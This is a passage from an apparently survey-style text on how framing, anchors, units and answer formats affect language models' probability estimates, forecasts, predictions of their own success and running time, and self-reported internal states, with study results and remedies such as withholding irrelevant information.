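Another common change of wording is to give the chance of failure instead of the chance of success. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested its effect on seven models with 240 invented decisions about health, money, careers and legal disputes. Each prompt gave either an option's chance of a good outcome or its chance of not achieving one, such as 60% or the equivalent 40%. The success rates were 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The model had to recommend the option, advise against it or answer "uncertain".

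The recommendation changed in 32.4% of the comparisons but reversed completely, from yes to no or from no to yes, in only 0.63%. A test that counted only complete reversals would have missed nearly all of the changes. When the prompt mentioned failure instead of success, the recommendation went from uncertain to no in 1,301 of the 2,153 changes and from yes to uncertain in another 681, so about 92% of the changes were a single step towards more negative advice.

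GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, changed its advice in 63% of cases. The others, which included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, changed theirs in 22% to 33%. Random variation accounts for only a small part of this. In a follow-up with three of the models and more conversational prompts, two runs of the same wording disagreed 7% of the time, compared with 34% for runs with different wordings.

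These results concern advice rather than probability estimates, because the prompt always stated the probability. The models also rated the risk of each option from 1 to 5, and the average rating was 0.29 points higher when the prompt mentioned failure. The difference was largest when success was least likely, at 0.54 points for a 20% success rate and 0.11 for an 80% rate. But a one-point difference in rating does not correspond to any particular change in probability. A model could correctly convert a 60% chance of success into a 40% chance of failure and still give more weight to whichever outcome the user mentions.

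Whether this is an error depends on what the model can infer about the user. Someone who writes about the chance of failure may be more worried about it, and more cautious advice could suit that person better. Zhang and colleagues accept that variation is sometimes justified when a prompt leaves out the user's preferences, and most of their scenarios have no single correct recommendation. When the prompt stated both probabilities, the advice changed in only 6.7% of cases, about as often as on repeated runs. When the prompt told the model to work out both probabilities itself, the advice changed in 22.8% of cases. Stating both probabilities also removes any hint about what worries the user, so the lower rate doesn't show whether the models had misjudged the risk or were responding to that hint.

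### Success rates and calculated probabilities

Jhang tested whether such descriptions change a probability that the model has to work out. The problems combined two groups that made up 60% and 40% of a population. One version gave each group's success rate and the other gave its failure rate, but both asked for the overall chance of success. For instance, success rates of 50% and 40% give 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 40 = 46%. The corresponding failure rates of 50% and 60% give an overall failure rate of 54%, which means the same 46% chance of success. A hint about the user's worries might justify a different recommendation, but it can't justify a different answer here because only one is correct.

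In a preregistered experiment with four models, direct answers to the two versions differed by 9.2 percentage points on average. Prompting the models to do the arithmetic step by step reduced both the difference and the average error to 0.00.

The average of 9.2 points is misleading because it comes almost entirely from Gemma 4 26B. Direct answers had an average error of 7.9 points across the four models, or about 31.6 in total. Jhang reports that another answer format reduced Gemma's error by 31.5 points, so its original error must have been at least that large. The errors of Qwen3-8B and the other two models must therefore have been close to zero.

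Jhang's exploratory test of response scales, which included three pairs of such problems, gave a different ranking of the models. On the scales other than 0–100, the gap between the two versions was 22 points for Nemotron 3.5 120B, 13 for GPT-4o-mini, 11 for Qwen3-8B and 7 for Gemma. GPT-OSS-120B, which reasoned before answering, had no gap. The effect of the description therefore seems to depend on the details of the task as well as on the model. Both experiments suggest that the gap is mostly a failure of calculation, which reasoning can prevent. Reasoning may help less with forecasts, where there may be no correct calculation to make.

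Some labels had little effect on newer models even without a calculation. Jhang asked how likely one of two everyday options was to be better for a person. The prompt described one option as the current choice or the default, and said that this label was random. None of the planned tests found a reliable effect of the label, though they don't rule out a small one. The opinion of an adviser who had looked at the person's circumstances did have a large effect, as it should.

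### Facts and hearsay

A question about the future often includes news, which can be presented as a fact or as something someone said. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) compared these wordings in 15 model configurations. Each item described a scene and asked how likely a statement about it was to be true. In other sessions, the prompt added a sentence that made the statement more or less likely, introduced by either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

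If p₊ is the probability after a supporting sentence and p₋ the probability after an opposing one, the average movement in the expected direction is

s = (p₊ − p₋) ÷ 2.

The probability before the new sentence cancels out. The table shows the change in percentage points after each kind of sentence for six of the configurations.

| Model | Fact, supporting | Fact, opposing | Hearsay, supporting | Hearsay, opposing |
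|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +25.9 | −24.7 | +23.3 | −16.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +25.4 | −18.6 | +24.0 | −13.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | +27.9 | −28.7 | +24.9 | −23.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +17.8 | −17.3 | +16.1 | −17.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | +15.9 | −21.3 | +15.0 | −18.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | +14.4 | −25.6 | +4.7 | −25.7 |

For GPT-6.1 Sol, s was 25.3 points for facts and 19.9 for hearsay. The movement was reliably smaller for hearsay than for facts in 13 of the 15 configurations, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. The exceptions were GPT-OSS-120B and the small Qwen3.5-4B.

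Giving less weight to an anonymous report is sensible, so this shift is not a distortion in itself. The materials record only whether a sentence should raise or lower the probability, and Jhang makes no claim about how large the change should be. Discounting opposing and supporting hearsay by different amounts is harder to justify. Hearsay reduced GPT-6.1 Sol's response to opposing sentences by a third but its response to supporting ones by only a tenth. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed a similar pattern, while OLMo-2-7B discounted only supporting hearsay. Jhang noticed these differences after seeing the results and did not test them formally. The opposing sentences may also have differed from the supporting ones in other ways.

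In some cases, the probability moved in the wrong direction. This happened with 9.2% of the facts and 11.7% of the hearsay for GPT-6.1 Sol, and with 16.3% and 22.1% for OLMo-2-7B. Jhang concludes that hearsay does more than shrink the response. But each probability came from a separate session, so it contained some random variation. That variation is more likely to reverse the measured direction when the true response is smaller, so reversals would increase somewhat even if hearsay only shrank the response.

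The wording also matters when a model already knows what happened. In the study of judgement biases, Jhang told models the outcome of an everyday situation, then asked them to set it aside and judge how likely it had been. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, but Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the outcome a lower probability than when it hadn't been told, by 1.9 points at low reasoning effort and 4.0 at high effort. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also gave lower probabilities. Without the instruction to set the outcome aside, Sonnet's estimates were 3.9 points higher. The situations come from a public dataset, so the models may have seen them in training. Even so, a researcher who tests a forecaster on past events should withhold the outcome rather than tell the model to ignore it.

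### Coherence checks on forecasts

Consistency checks work even for a forecast for 2100, because they need no outcome. The simplest, which Imel and Qi used on small models, compares an event A with its opposite:

P(A) + P(not A) = 1.

Suppose a model gives a 35% chance that a recession will begin next year and, in another session, a 75% chance that none will. These probabilities add up to 110% instead of 100%. If the model bought bets at those prices, someone who sold it a bet on each outcome would be guaranteed a profit of $0.10 per $1 payout, which is known as a Dutch book. The sum doesn't show which answer to change, because 25% and 75%, 35% and 65%, and 32% and 68% all add up to 100%.

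The two questions must be exact opposites. "The economy will grow next year" and "a recession will begin next year" are not, because the economy could stagnate. For such a pair, probabilities that don't sum to 1 may be coherent.

Related events allow further checks. "A and B" can never be more likely than B alone, and for any two events

P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B).

The probabilities of A and B should add up to the probability of both plus the probability of at least one. If a model gives 30% to A, 20% to B, 10% to both and 50% to at least one, the first sum is 50% and the second is 60%. Jhang reports that Zhu and Griffiths found in 2024 that models violated such identities, though larger models did so less. That result is now mainly of historical interest. Jhang also cites 2026 work by Imannezhad and colleagues, in which GPT-5 violated a rule for combined events in 18.8% of its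 judgements and people did so in 58.5% of theirs.

Checks for consistency can give different results when the questions appear together. One of Jhang's items describes a keen hiker and birdwatcher, then asks how likely he is to be a long-haul truck driver who belongs to a birdwatching club. The models rated this combination and its parts either in separate sessions or in a single answer. With a single answer, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated the combination 2.3 to 3.4 points lower relative to its less likely part, so separate sessions are the stricter test. This difference is an average and doesn't show how often the models rated the combination as more likely than one of its parts. In separate sessions, Sonnet and the high-effort version of Gemini already rated the combination lower than its less likely part on average, as they should.

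Averages can also hide violations. In another of Jhang's experiments, four models estimated the probabilities of three options, exactly one of which had to be true. The totals averaged 100.3% when the models rated each option separately and 102.6% when they rated all three together with an instruction to make them add up to 100%. Rescaling each set of separate answers to add up to 100% reduced their average error from 8.4 to 7.0 points. This would have changed almost nothing if every total had already been within a fraction of a point of 100%, so many totals must have been clearly too high or too low and largely cancelled out in the average.

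The most useful check on small probabilities may be to divide an event into many mutually exclusive parts and add up the model's estimates. Suppose a model never gives a non-zero risk below 1%. If it were asked about 200 disasters, of which at most one can happen, and never answered 0, its estimates would add up to at least 200%. That total is impossible, even though no single estimate looks absurd. The check could therefore reveal a lower limit in a model's answers without waiting to see whether any disaster happens.

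### Why coherent answers can share a bias

A coherent set of answers can still be far from the truth. Suppose a model gives a 2% chance of extinction from AI, 1% from nuclear war, 1% from a pandemic, 1% from all other causes and 95% for no extinction. These add up to 100%, but they would also add up to 100% if every risk were divided by 750,000 and the remainder went to survival. Checking the total therefore cannot show whether a 5% chance of extinction is more accurate than a chance of 1 in 15 million.

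A model's answers can be consistent with each other and still be biased if the same influence shifts them all in a compatible way. For example, if every question asks for a percentage, the format may inflate the model's estimates of all small risks. Those estimates could then agree with each other but not with the model's answers in odds. Comparing answers across formats, such as 5% with 1 in 20, can reveal this bias, while asking more questions in the same format may not.

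Human forecasts are another possible source of shared bias. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that many test questions come from prediction platforms, whose human forecasts may be in a model's training data or in the documents it retrieves. A model that matches human accuracy may be copying those forecasts. If the people on a platform overestimate the probability of rare events, a model that copies them will do the same, and its answers will be about as coherent as theirs. Agreement between several models is weak evidence that their answers are right if they all learned from the same forecasts.

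A model's forecasts can even be coherent because they all assume the same outcome, in which case they will all be wrong if that outcome doesn't happen. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of predicting US politics in 2025 from the standpoint of 2023, when each party had about an even chance of winning the presidential election. If the answers to 100 questions all depend on the winner, a forecaster who says 50% every time gets a Brier score of 0.25 whoever wins. A forecaster who answers as though a particular party had already won has equal chances of getting a perfect 0 or the worst possible score of 1. This second strategy is worse on average, but only it can reach the top of a ranking.

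## Models' estimates of their own ability, speed and states

A company that uses a language model as an agent may ask it beforehand whether it can do a job and how long the job will take. The company can use the answers to decide whether to give the job to that model, a stronger one or a person. It can later check both answers by testing the work and timing the run. A model's rating of its own happiness can't be checked against an outcome in this way. Researchers can compare the rating with a signal that a probe reads from the model's activations, but they first have to choose which signal to call happiness. They have not agreed on what to measure for effort.

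There is plenty of evidence that models' self-assessments are inaccurate, but few experiments have tested whether they depend on the unit, a sample answer or the response scale. Testing this requires varying those features of the prompt, whereas a single prompt is enough to show that self-assessments don't match outcomes.

### Predicted success

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python tasks, and had them attempt the tasks separately. The researchers switched reasoning off, because a reasoning model could otherwise solve the task before giving its estimate. Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved, though most gave somewhat higher probabilities to tasks they solved than to tasks they failed. More capable Claude models were less overconfident,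 but the Llama and GPT models did not show this trend.

In a second experiment, the models received nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. If the probability of success is p, accepting a contract earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars on average, so to maximize expected profit, a model should accept when p is above 0.5. The researchers chose the contracts so that each model had a 50% chance of being able to solve any given one. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates after failures and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 earned more because it soon responded to failures by accepting only about half the contracts, although its stated probabilities fell much less than its acceptance rate. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as aversion to risk.

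Models' estimates of their own success don't reliably become more accurate as they work through a task. When the researchers asked for a new estimate after each step of longer software tasks, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average, and only GPT-4o became much less so. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) also found that agents were less well calibrated after doing the work than before. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), average confidence fell from 77% halfway through long tasks to 65% at the end, but the agents succeeded on only 31% of the tasks.

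In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) compared models' predictions of their own success on two sets of terminal tasks, in which an agent types commands to do things such as configure a server or repair a program. GLM-5.2 is a strong open-weight model, and the other two have about 9 billion parameters. The table shows how often each model solved a task on a single attempt and by how many percentage points its average prediction exceeded that rate.

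| Model | Easier set: solved | Easier set: overestimate | Harder set: solved | Harder set: overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 | 62.3% | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 | 31.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 | 21.6% | 41 |

On the easier set, the models' success rates differ by 31 points, but the average predictions implied by these figures differ by only about 9, from 77% to 86%. The small models therefore look more overconfident mainly because they fail more often but predict nearly the same success rate. On one task, for example, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted 88%, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

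Some agents give a default value whatever the task. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter agent that had not yet been trained to predict its failures gave a confidence of 0.50 at the start of each of 64 test tasks. The agent always wrote its most likely answer.

A default answer can also make one model look overconfident and another underconfident. In *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), agents recreated existing programs and scored their own work from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 often gave themselves about 80, and these self-scores were 20 points too high on average. The newer Opus 5 usually underestimated its results, typically by more than 10 points. Always answering 85 would produce much the same pattern, because Opus 5 achieved about 97% and the two older models 60% to 65%. The self-scores did vary somewhat. After very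 poor attempts at one program, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave themselves about 70, but their true scores were 7% and 14.5%.

A model can also express a self-assessment as a decision. In Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Qwen3 and OLMo2 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters chose between answering a question themselves and delegating it to a stronger system. The researchers had each model try every question five times to find out which choice was right. For each of the two decisions, they calculated

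F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R),

where P is the share of those decisions that were right, and R is the share of questions calling for that decision on which the model made it. Their main score is the average of the two F1 values. A model that can solve 82% of the questions and attempts all of them has an F1 of 0.90 for attempting and 0 for delegating, so its score is only 0.45.

The untrained Qwen3-4B scored 0.51 on maths questions, little better than a model that never delegates. Changing the prompt did not make its decisions about when to delegate reliable. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct decisions raised the score to 0.80 without reducing the model's ability to solve the problems. Training on explanations written by a stronger model worked less well. Qwen3-4B then attempted 82.4% of the questions, close to the 81.8% it could solve, but only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right,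 fewer than if it had attempted every question.

These results come from comparing models' answers with outcomes, so they show that the estimates are inaccurate, but not whether a model would give an equivalent estimate of its success on a scale of 0 to 20, or after seeing "40%" instead of "90%" as a sample answer.

### Running time

Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, had four models estimate how long 68 short tasks would take them, such as summarizing a text or fixing a bug, and then timed the work. The paper's headline result, estimates 4 to 7 times too long, applies only to GPT-5 and GPT-4o; the two small open models mostly underestimated. The table also includes three newer agents that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested on 222 generally longer tasks. The table's ratios are medians for the short tasks and geometric means for the longer ones.

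| Model | Tasks | Unit requested | Estimate ÷ running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68 short tasks | seconds | 6.1 |
| GPT-4o | 68 short tasks | seconds | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68 short tasks | seconds | 0.78 |
| OLMo3-7B | 68 short tasks | seconds | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 222 agent tasks | minutes | about 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 222 agent tasks | minutes | 1.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 222 agent tasks | minutes | 1.3 |

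The newest agents have a much smaller bias, but their individual forecasts were still typically off by a factor of 2.9 for Astra and 2.6 for Fable. The table can't isolate the effect of the unit, because the models and tasks also differ. Neither study collected estimates for the same task in both seconds and minutes.

Garikaparthi's prompt asked for seconds but gave "30 seconds" and "2 minutes" as sample replies. The easiest tasks took GPT-5 and GPT-4o only a few seconds, so estimates drawn towards either sample would have been too long. But the samples are unlikely to fully explain the overestimates. A separate question, asked after the task, contained no sample duration, and GPT-4o still estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8.

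Garikaparthi suggests that models rely on what they have learned about how long tasks take people. This is plausible because training text contains many descriptions of human work and probably few timings of the model itself. A preliminary experiment in *AgentTime* partly tested this idea. In 4,100 separate sessions, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol estimated how long tasks would take "you", another AI agent or a skilled human professional. Fable's estimates for a human were about four times its estimates for itself, and Sol's were about three times. For rebuilding one large program, Fable estimated 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 minutes for a person.

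The models therefore don't simply repeat human durations. But on short tasks they predicted that they would be no faster than a person, and their forecasts were less accurate than on long tasks. Human durations may still act as a default for short tasks. The models may also start from the human duration and adjust too little, but testing this would require an experiment that varies the human duration given in the prompt.

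Rounding could produce the same error on short tasks. If a task takes 20 seconds and an agent answers in whole minutes, it must answer either 0 or 1 minute, and 1 minute is three times the actual duration. The prompt in *AgentTime* didn't require whole numbers, but Fable 5.1 gave 0 minutes for two tasks, which suggests that it sometimes rounded. Asking for seconds would remove this problem. If the error then disappeared, it would have come from the unit rather than from a mistaken idea of the model's speed.

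When recreating programs, the older agents Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 predicted roughly an hour and a half for most of them. Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average, so its forecasts looked accurate, while GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes and its forecasts were about four times too long. Newer agents' forecasts rise almost in proportion to the actual running time, but the median forecast was still 15 minutes for each of Sol, Astra and Fable 5.1, whose median running times were 6, 10 and 13 minutes. If 15 is partly a habitual number, the agents might still answer "15" when the unit changes, which is another reason to repeat the test in seconds.

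Ofengenden and Andriushchenko varied the wording of the question. Replacing "complete" with "finish" changed the estimates by 11% for Fable 5 and 7% for Sol, and replacing "a skilled human professional" with "a human expert" changed them by about 3%. These effects are small compared with the difference between a model and a human worker, which legitimately changes the estimate. The same design could test the effect of units by replacing "seconds" with "minutes".

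Some error in a model's time estimates is unavoidable because the model has no information about the hardware it runs on. Garikaparthi estimates that the same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre processor and 20 seconds on a home computer.

Agents can estimate very accurately how long a finished task took, but they rely on timestamps in the record of their work rather than a sense of time. When agents in *AgentTime* could read those timestamps, Sol's estimates for 23 finished tasks were typically off by only 7%. Without the timestamps and other clues, Sol was typically off by a factor of 5.4, and Astra and Fable 5.1 by about 2.6. Astra initially gave no number in 29 of 46 cases. Most of the error for Sol and Astra came from short science questions, where an answer in whole minutes is especially crude.

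### Ratings of effort and ability

A model's rating of its own effort can be useful if it predicts mistakes, even without agreement on what effort means for a model. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models attempt 38 kinds of task and then rate seven aspects of each attempt from 1 to 10, including effort, ability, confidence and pleasantness. In most models, high effort ratings or low ability ratings identified wrong answers at least as well as low confidence ratings did. Effort ratings were most useful for reasoning tasks, and ability and confidence ratings for recall tasks. Pleasantness and the other emotional ratings added little.

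The best rating for each model improved AUROC, which measures how well scores rank right answers above wrong ones, by about 7 to 10 percentage points over confidence. A user who chose one rating in advance should expect a smaller gain, because the best of the seven was picked after seeing the results and some ratings will do well by chance. Averaging all seven ratings did worse than using confidence alone.

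Effort ratings also seemed less overoptimistic than confidence estimates. But an effort rating of 4 out of 10 isn't a probability of success, so the comparison depends on how the researchers convert ratings into probabilities.

This is one of the few studies of self-assessment to vary the response format. Bhattacharyya and colleagues report that the ratings remained stable when the models used words instead of numbers, and when they rated one aspect at a time. The stability under separate rating is reassuring because in the main experiment the confidence rating came after six other numbers that could have acted as anchors. The study did not compare different numerical ranges or sample ratings, so its result is compatible with Dai and Wang's finding that a scale's step size affects how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

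### Reports of internal states

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, compared models' ratings of their own states with probes. To build a probe for happiness, they had a model answer neutral questions under an instruction that made it sound happy and under another that made it sound sad. If h₊ and h₋ are the average activations in the two cases, the probe is the direction

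v = (h₊ − h₋) ÷ |h₊ − h₋|.

A later reply with average activations h gets the score h · v, which is higher when h is more like the activations of the happy answers. The researchers averaged this score over several neighbouring layers. They built similar probes for interest, focus and impulsivity.

Llama-3.2-3B held 40 ten-turn conversations about everyday subjects, with another model playing the user. After each turn, the researchers asked it, in a copy of the conversation, to rate one of its states from 0 to 9. The model's most likely digit hardly varied, and for focus and impulsivity it was often the same in all 40 conversations. The researchers therefore averaged all ten digits, weighted by their token probabilities. This average captures variation that is lost in the single written digit, as it also does for confidence scores.

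The rank correlation between the weighted ratings and the probe scores was 0.76 for interest, 0.68 for happiness, 0.51 for impulsivity and 0.40 for focus. When the researchers shifted the activations along a probe's direction, the corresponding rating moved the same way. The results were less consistent in other models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was above 0.9 for happiness and interest, but close to zero for impulsivity and slightly negative for focus.

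Martorell and Bianchi call this introspection, meaning only that the rating depends causally on the matching internal signal, not that the model feels anything. Even in this limited sense, the signal may not be specific to the model's own state. A cheerful conversation could raise both the probe score and the model's rating, just as it would probably raise an outside reader's rating. Shifting the activations towards those of happy answers might also make cheerful text of any kind more likely, including a high number. A useful control would have the model rate the user's happiness too. If shifting the activations changed that rating just as much, the original result would be weak evidence of self-knowledge. The experiment also used only one scale, so it can't show whether the ratings would agree with those on a scale from 1 to 7.

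*Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026) tests whether demonstrations in the prompt change what models report about internal states. The three models tested had 7 to 9 billion parameters and reported in words, not numbers. For example, a model had to describe how it would answer a question if researchers shifted its activations towards joy, when the prompt included answers it had given under a shift towards anger. In this example, the score is the report's overlap in wording with the anger answer minus its overlap with the joy answer, so a positive value means the report is closer to the wrong answer.

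Average scores were between −0.012 and −0.025 without demonstrations and rose to between 0.030 and 0.114 with four misleading demonstrations. The answers the models gave under the correct shift scored between −0.75 and −0.96, so the largest effect, in Llama, was about 14% of the distance between the score for those answers and zero. The near-zero scores without demonstrations also suggest that the models could barely predict their own answers.

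The label on the demonstrations mattered too. When the prompt led Gemma to treat the anger answers as examples of joy, the score was 0.094, compared with −0.016 when the prompt identified them correctly. A model that can't tell how it would behave may reasonably follow examples presented as relevant, but an accurate report would then be evidence about the examples rather than about self-knowledge. The experiment also doesn't show that a sample number shifts a rating of the model's current state. Adding a sample rating of 3 or 8 to Martorell and Bianchi's question would test that.

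### Whether a model can tell that an anchor moved it

A model that could detect when an anchor had changed its answer could warn the user. *The Self-Report Inversion*, a small study from May 2026, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on thirty factual questions, each with a misleading figure. One prompt included the claim that some sources put Senegal's population at 54 million, about three times the true number. The models also had to list anything in the prompt that could bias their estimate.

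When the models listed what could have biased their estimates, they named the misleading figure almost every time, whether they wrote the list before or after the estimate. The figure had moved the median answer by 15% or more in only 8 of the 60 combinations of question and model. The lists may still have been correct, because they covered possible influences, whether or not those had an effect. In a follow-up, the models had to list only what had actually changed their estimate, and they named the figure in 8.9% of cases when the list came first and 5.0% when the estimate came first.

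These answers were somewhat informative. In the follow-up, 24 of the 360 estimates had moved at least 15% towards the misleading figure, and the models reported its influence in 10 of those cases. They also reported it for 15 of the other 336 estimates. Someone relying on these reports would have missed 14 of the 24 large shifts, and 15 of the 25 reports of influence were about estimates that had moved less than 15% or not at all.

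A model may not need insight into its own computation to give such a warning. In seven of the eight affected combinations, the median answer was exactly the number in the prompt, so the model could detect the influence by comparing the two. It may also have treated the figure as evidence, since the prompt attributed it to sources. Only one combination showed the partial pull typical of anchoring in people, and one case is too few to tell whether models can detect that kind of influence.

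A model that can identify an anchor may still shift its estimate toward it. Kraishan found that telling models to restate every number in the prompt reduced the average shift by only about a tenth.

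## Elicitation methods that reduce or expose the distortion

Some methods aim to remove the influence of an anchor, unit or wording on the answer, while others only measure it. Removal is harder to demonstrate, because an experimenter has to show both that the influence is gone and that the answers have not become less accurate. Measuring the influence only requires asking the same question in several ways.

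### Telling the model to ignore the number

The obvious remedy, telling the model to ignore the anchor, has a poor record. In the early study *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o twelve questions from a forecasting game. One asked for the coming Sunday's temperature in Ottawa and gave the previous Sunday's temperature, 68°F, along with a player's prediction of either 60°F or 76°F. GPT-4o's average answers after the two predictions were 15.3 degrees apart, and 15.6 with an instruction to ignore the prediction. Over the twelve questions, the median gap between GPT-4o's answers was 96% of the gap between the predictions without the instruction and 97% with it. Having the models reason step by step, state general principles first or reflect on their answers also brought no significant improvement. However, these were older models, and the instruction was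 a mixed message because it called the prediction an expert's answer while telling them to ignore it.

A warning can also seem to work when it doesn't. When Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade a summary, its average score was 4.25 without any record of earlier attempts and 3.82 with one. Adding a warning to disregard the record raised both scores, to 4.50 without the record and 4.04 with it, so the gap did not shrink. Without the 4.50 result, the warning would have seemed to remove about half of the record's effect. A test of any remedy therefore needs a version that contains the remedy but not the anchor. The warning did work on the marketing messages, where GPT-4.1 chose between labels, so its success may depend on the task.

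Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, compared telling models to ignore information with withholding it. They asked two models for yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Mentioning the person's race and gender changed the odds of a "yes" by a typical factor of 3.8 in Qwen2.5-7B and 47 in GPT-4.1. When the prompt told the models to ignore race and gender, these factors grew to about 12 and 100, although some of the average differences between groups shrank. Asking the models to imagine they didn't know these facts moved the decisions even more.

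Christian and Mazor then let the models send a prompt without these details to a fresh copy of themselves. The copy can't respond to facts it never receives, but GPT-4.1 used this option in only 24% of cases when told to ignore race and gender. Software that removes the details automatically would be more dependable. The experiment did not involve numeric anchors, but the same approach applies to them. Kapetanovic and colleagues also recommend leaving irrelevant earlier scores out of the prompt. Removing a number requires someone to recognise that it is irrelevant. Removal also can't help with units and response scales, because every question that asks for a number needs an answer format.

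### Reasoning and reflection

Huang and colleagues used their SynAnchors questions to test several remedies on two small models. The table shows the share of questions on which each model was still anchored.

| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Request to think carefully | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Relevant background knowledge | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| Extra turn to improve the answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
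| Fine-tuning on unanchored conversations | 33.3% | 37.0% |
| Contrasting an early layer with the last one (two settings) | 37.5%, 38.5% | 40.0%, 38.0% |
| Setting a standard before answering | 24.7% | 40.8% |

The dataset has only 100 questions, so a difference of two or three percentage points amounts to two or three questions. The only large improvement came when Llama set out a standard for its answer before giving it. This reduced the share of comparison questions with anchored answers from 38% to 19%, but slightly raised the share for stray numbers. In Qwen, the same method reduced anchoring on comparisons but increased it on stray numbers from 35% to 50%, which cancelled the benefit. Reflection, in which a model gets a second turn to improve its answer, made both models worse.

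Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce bias in Kraishan's experiment. The reasoning models were slightly more biased than their non-reasoning counterparts in all four model families, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment also shows that a model's reasoning setting is a poor measure of how much it reasons. GPT-5.1 used almost the same number of tokens with a limit of 8,192 as with 1,024, and DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the lower limit in 79% of its responses.

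### Anchors and arguments from both sides

Lou and Sun had more success when they gave GPT-4 both predictions at once. For Ottawa, its average answer was 68.5°F, close to its original answer of 68°F, which it gave without either prediction. The average was also close to the original on the other seven questions where the two predictions lay on opposite sides of the original answer. On the remaining four, both predictions lay on the same side, and the answer stayed well away from the original. For example, one answer was 6 without predictions and 10 with both.

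It is hard to tell how the second prediction affected the answer. In the Ottawa example, GPT-4 could have averaged the two predictions, 60 and 76, or returned to the previous Sunday's temperature, since both give 68. The method is also awkward in practice because someone must already know roughly where the answer is to place anchors on both sides of it.

Another option is to ask the model why the anchor might be wrong. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer proposed this method for people in 2000 and called it "considering the opposite". It is meant to offset selective recall by bringing contrary facts to mind. None of the studies above tested it on language models. Lou and Sun's reflection prompt is the most similar, but a model can reflect on its answer without arguing against the anchor.

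A test would need prompts with a high anchor, a low anchor and no anchor, each with and without the request for contrary reasons. The prompts with no anchor matter because the request could make the model overcorrect. A model that has just listed five reasons why a tower can't be 450 metres tall might then estimate too low a height.

### Several estimates in one answer

Averaging several estimates from the same person can improve accuracy, because some of the errors cancel out. Jhang tested a similar method on models by asking for five estimates in one answer, with weights adding up to 1. For the birdwatching truck driver, GPT-6.1 Sol gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with most of the weight on 1% and 2%. The weighted average was 1.925%. When asked for a single estimate in another session, the model answered 2%. The model writes each of the five estimates after seeing the ones before it, so they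 are not independent samples.

Extra estimates reduced anchoring in one model and increased it in another. In Qwen3-8B, the average index for random numbers fell from about 0.95 to 0.34, so the answer after the high anchor was only 1.3 times the answer after the low one. In GPT-OSS-120B, the index rose from 0.04 to 0.20, so the two answers differed by 17%. Jhang reports these averages as descriptive results. One possible explanation is that extra estimates weaken the anchor's influence on a model that would otherwise copy it, but lead a model that would otherwise ignore the anchor to take it into account.

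A simpler task shows how asking for extra estimates can increase error. Jhang told models that something had happened and then asked for its probability, which should be 100%. Asking for five estimates instead of one increased GPT-OSS-120B's average error by 10.7 percentage points. This was the only effect in 45 planned tests that clearly exceeded the smallest size Jhang considered important. When the right answer is at the end of the scale, any estimate that differs from it moves the average away from it. Claude Sonnet 5.5's average error nevertheless fell by 4.2 points.

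Jhang's preregistered experiment on success and failure rates also tested the request for several estimates separately from the request for weights. The table shows average errors, in percentage points, for problems about a condition and an imperfect test and for problems that combine two groups. The last column shows the gap between answers based on success rates and answers based on failure rates.

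| Form of answer | Error, condition and test | Error, two groups | Gap, success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| Arithmetic, then one number | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Five estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Five estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Asking for weights added 2.75 and 2.05 points to the errors and 3.88 points to the gap. The request must have led the models to write worse estimates, because when Jhang ignored the weights and took a plain average of the same estimates, the results changed by less than 0.1 points. The apparent benefit of five estimates on the two-group problems came largely from Gemma, and doing the arithmetic worked at least as well on every measure.

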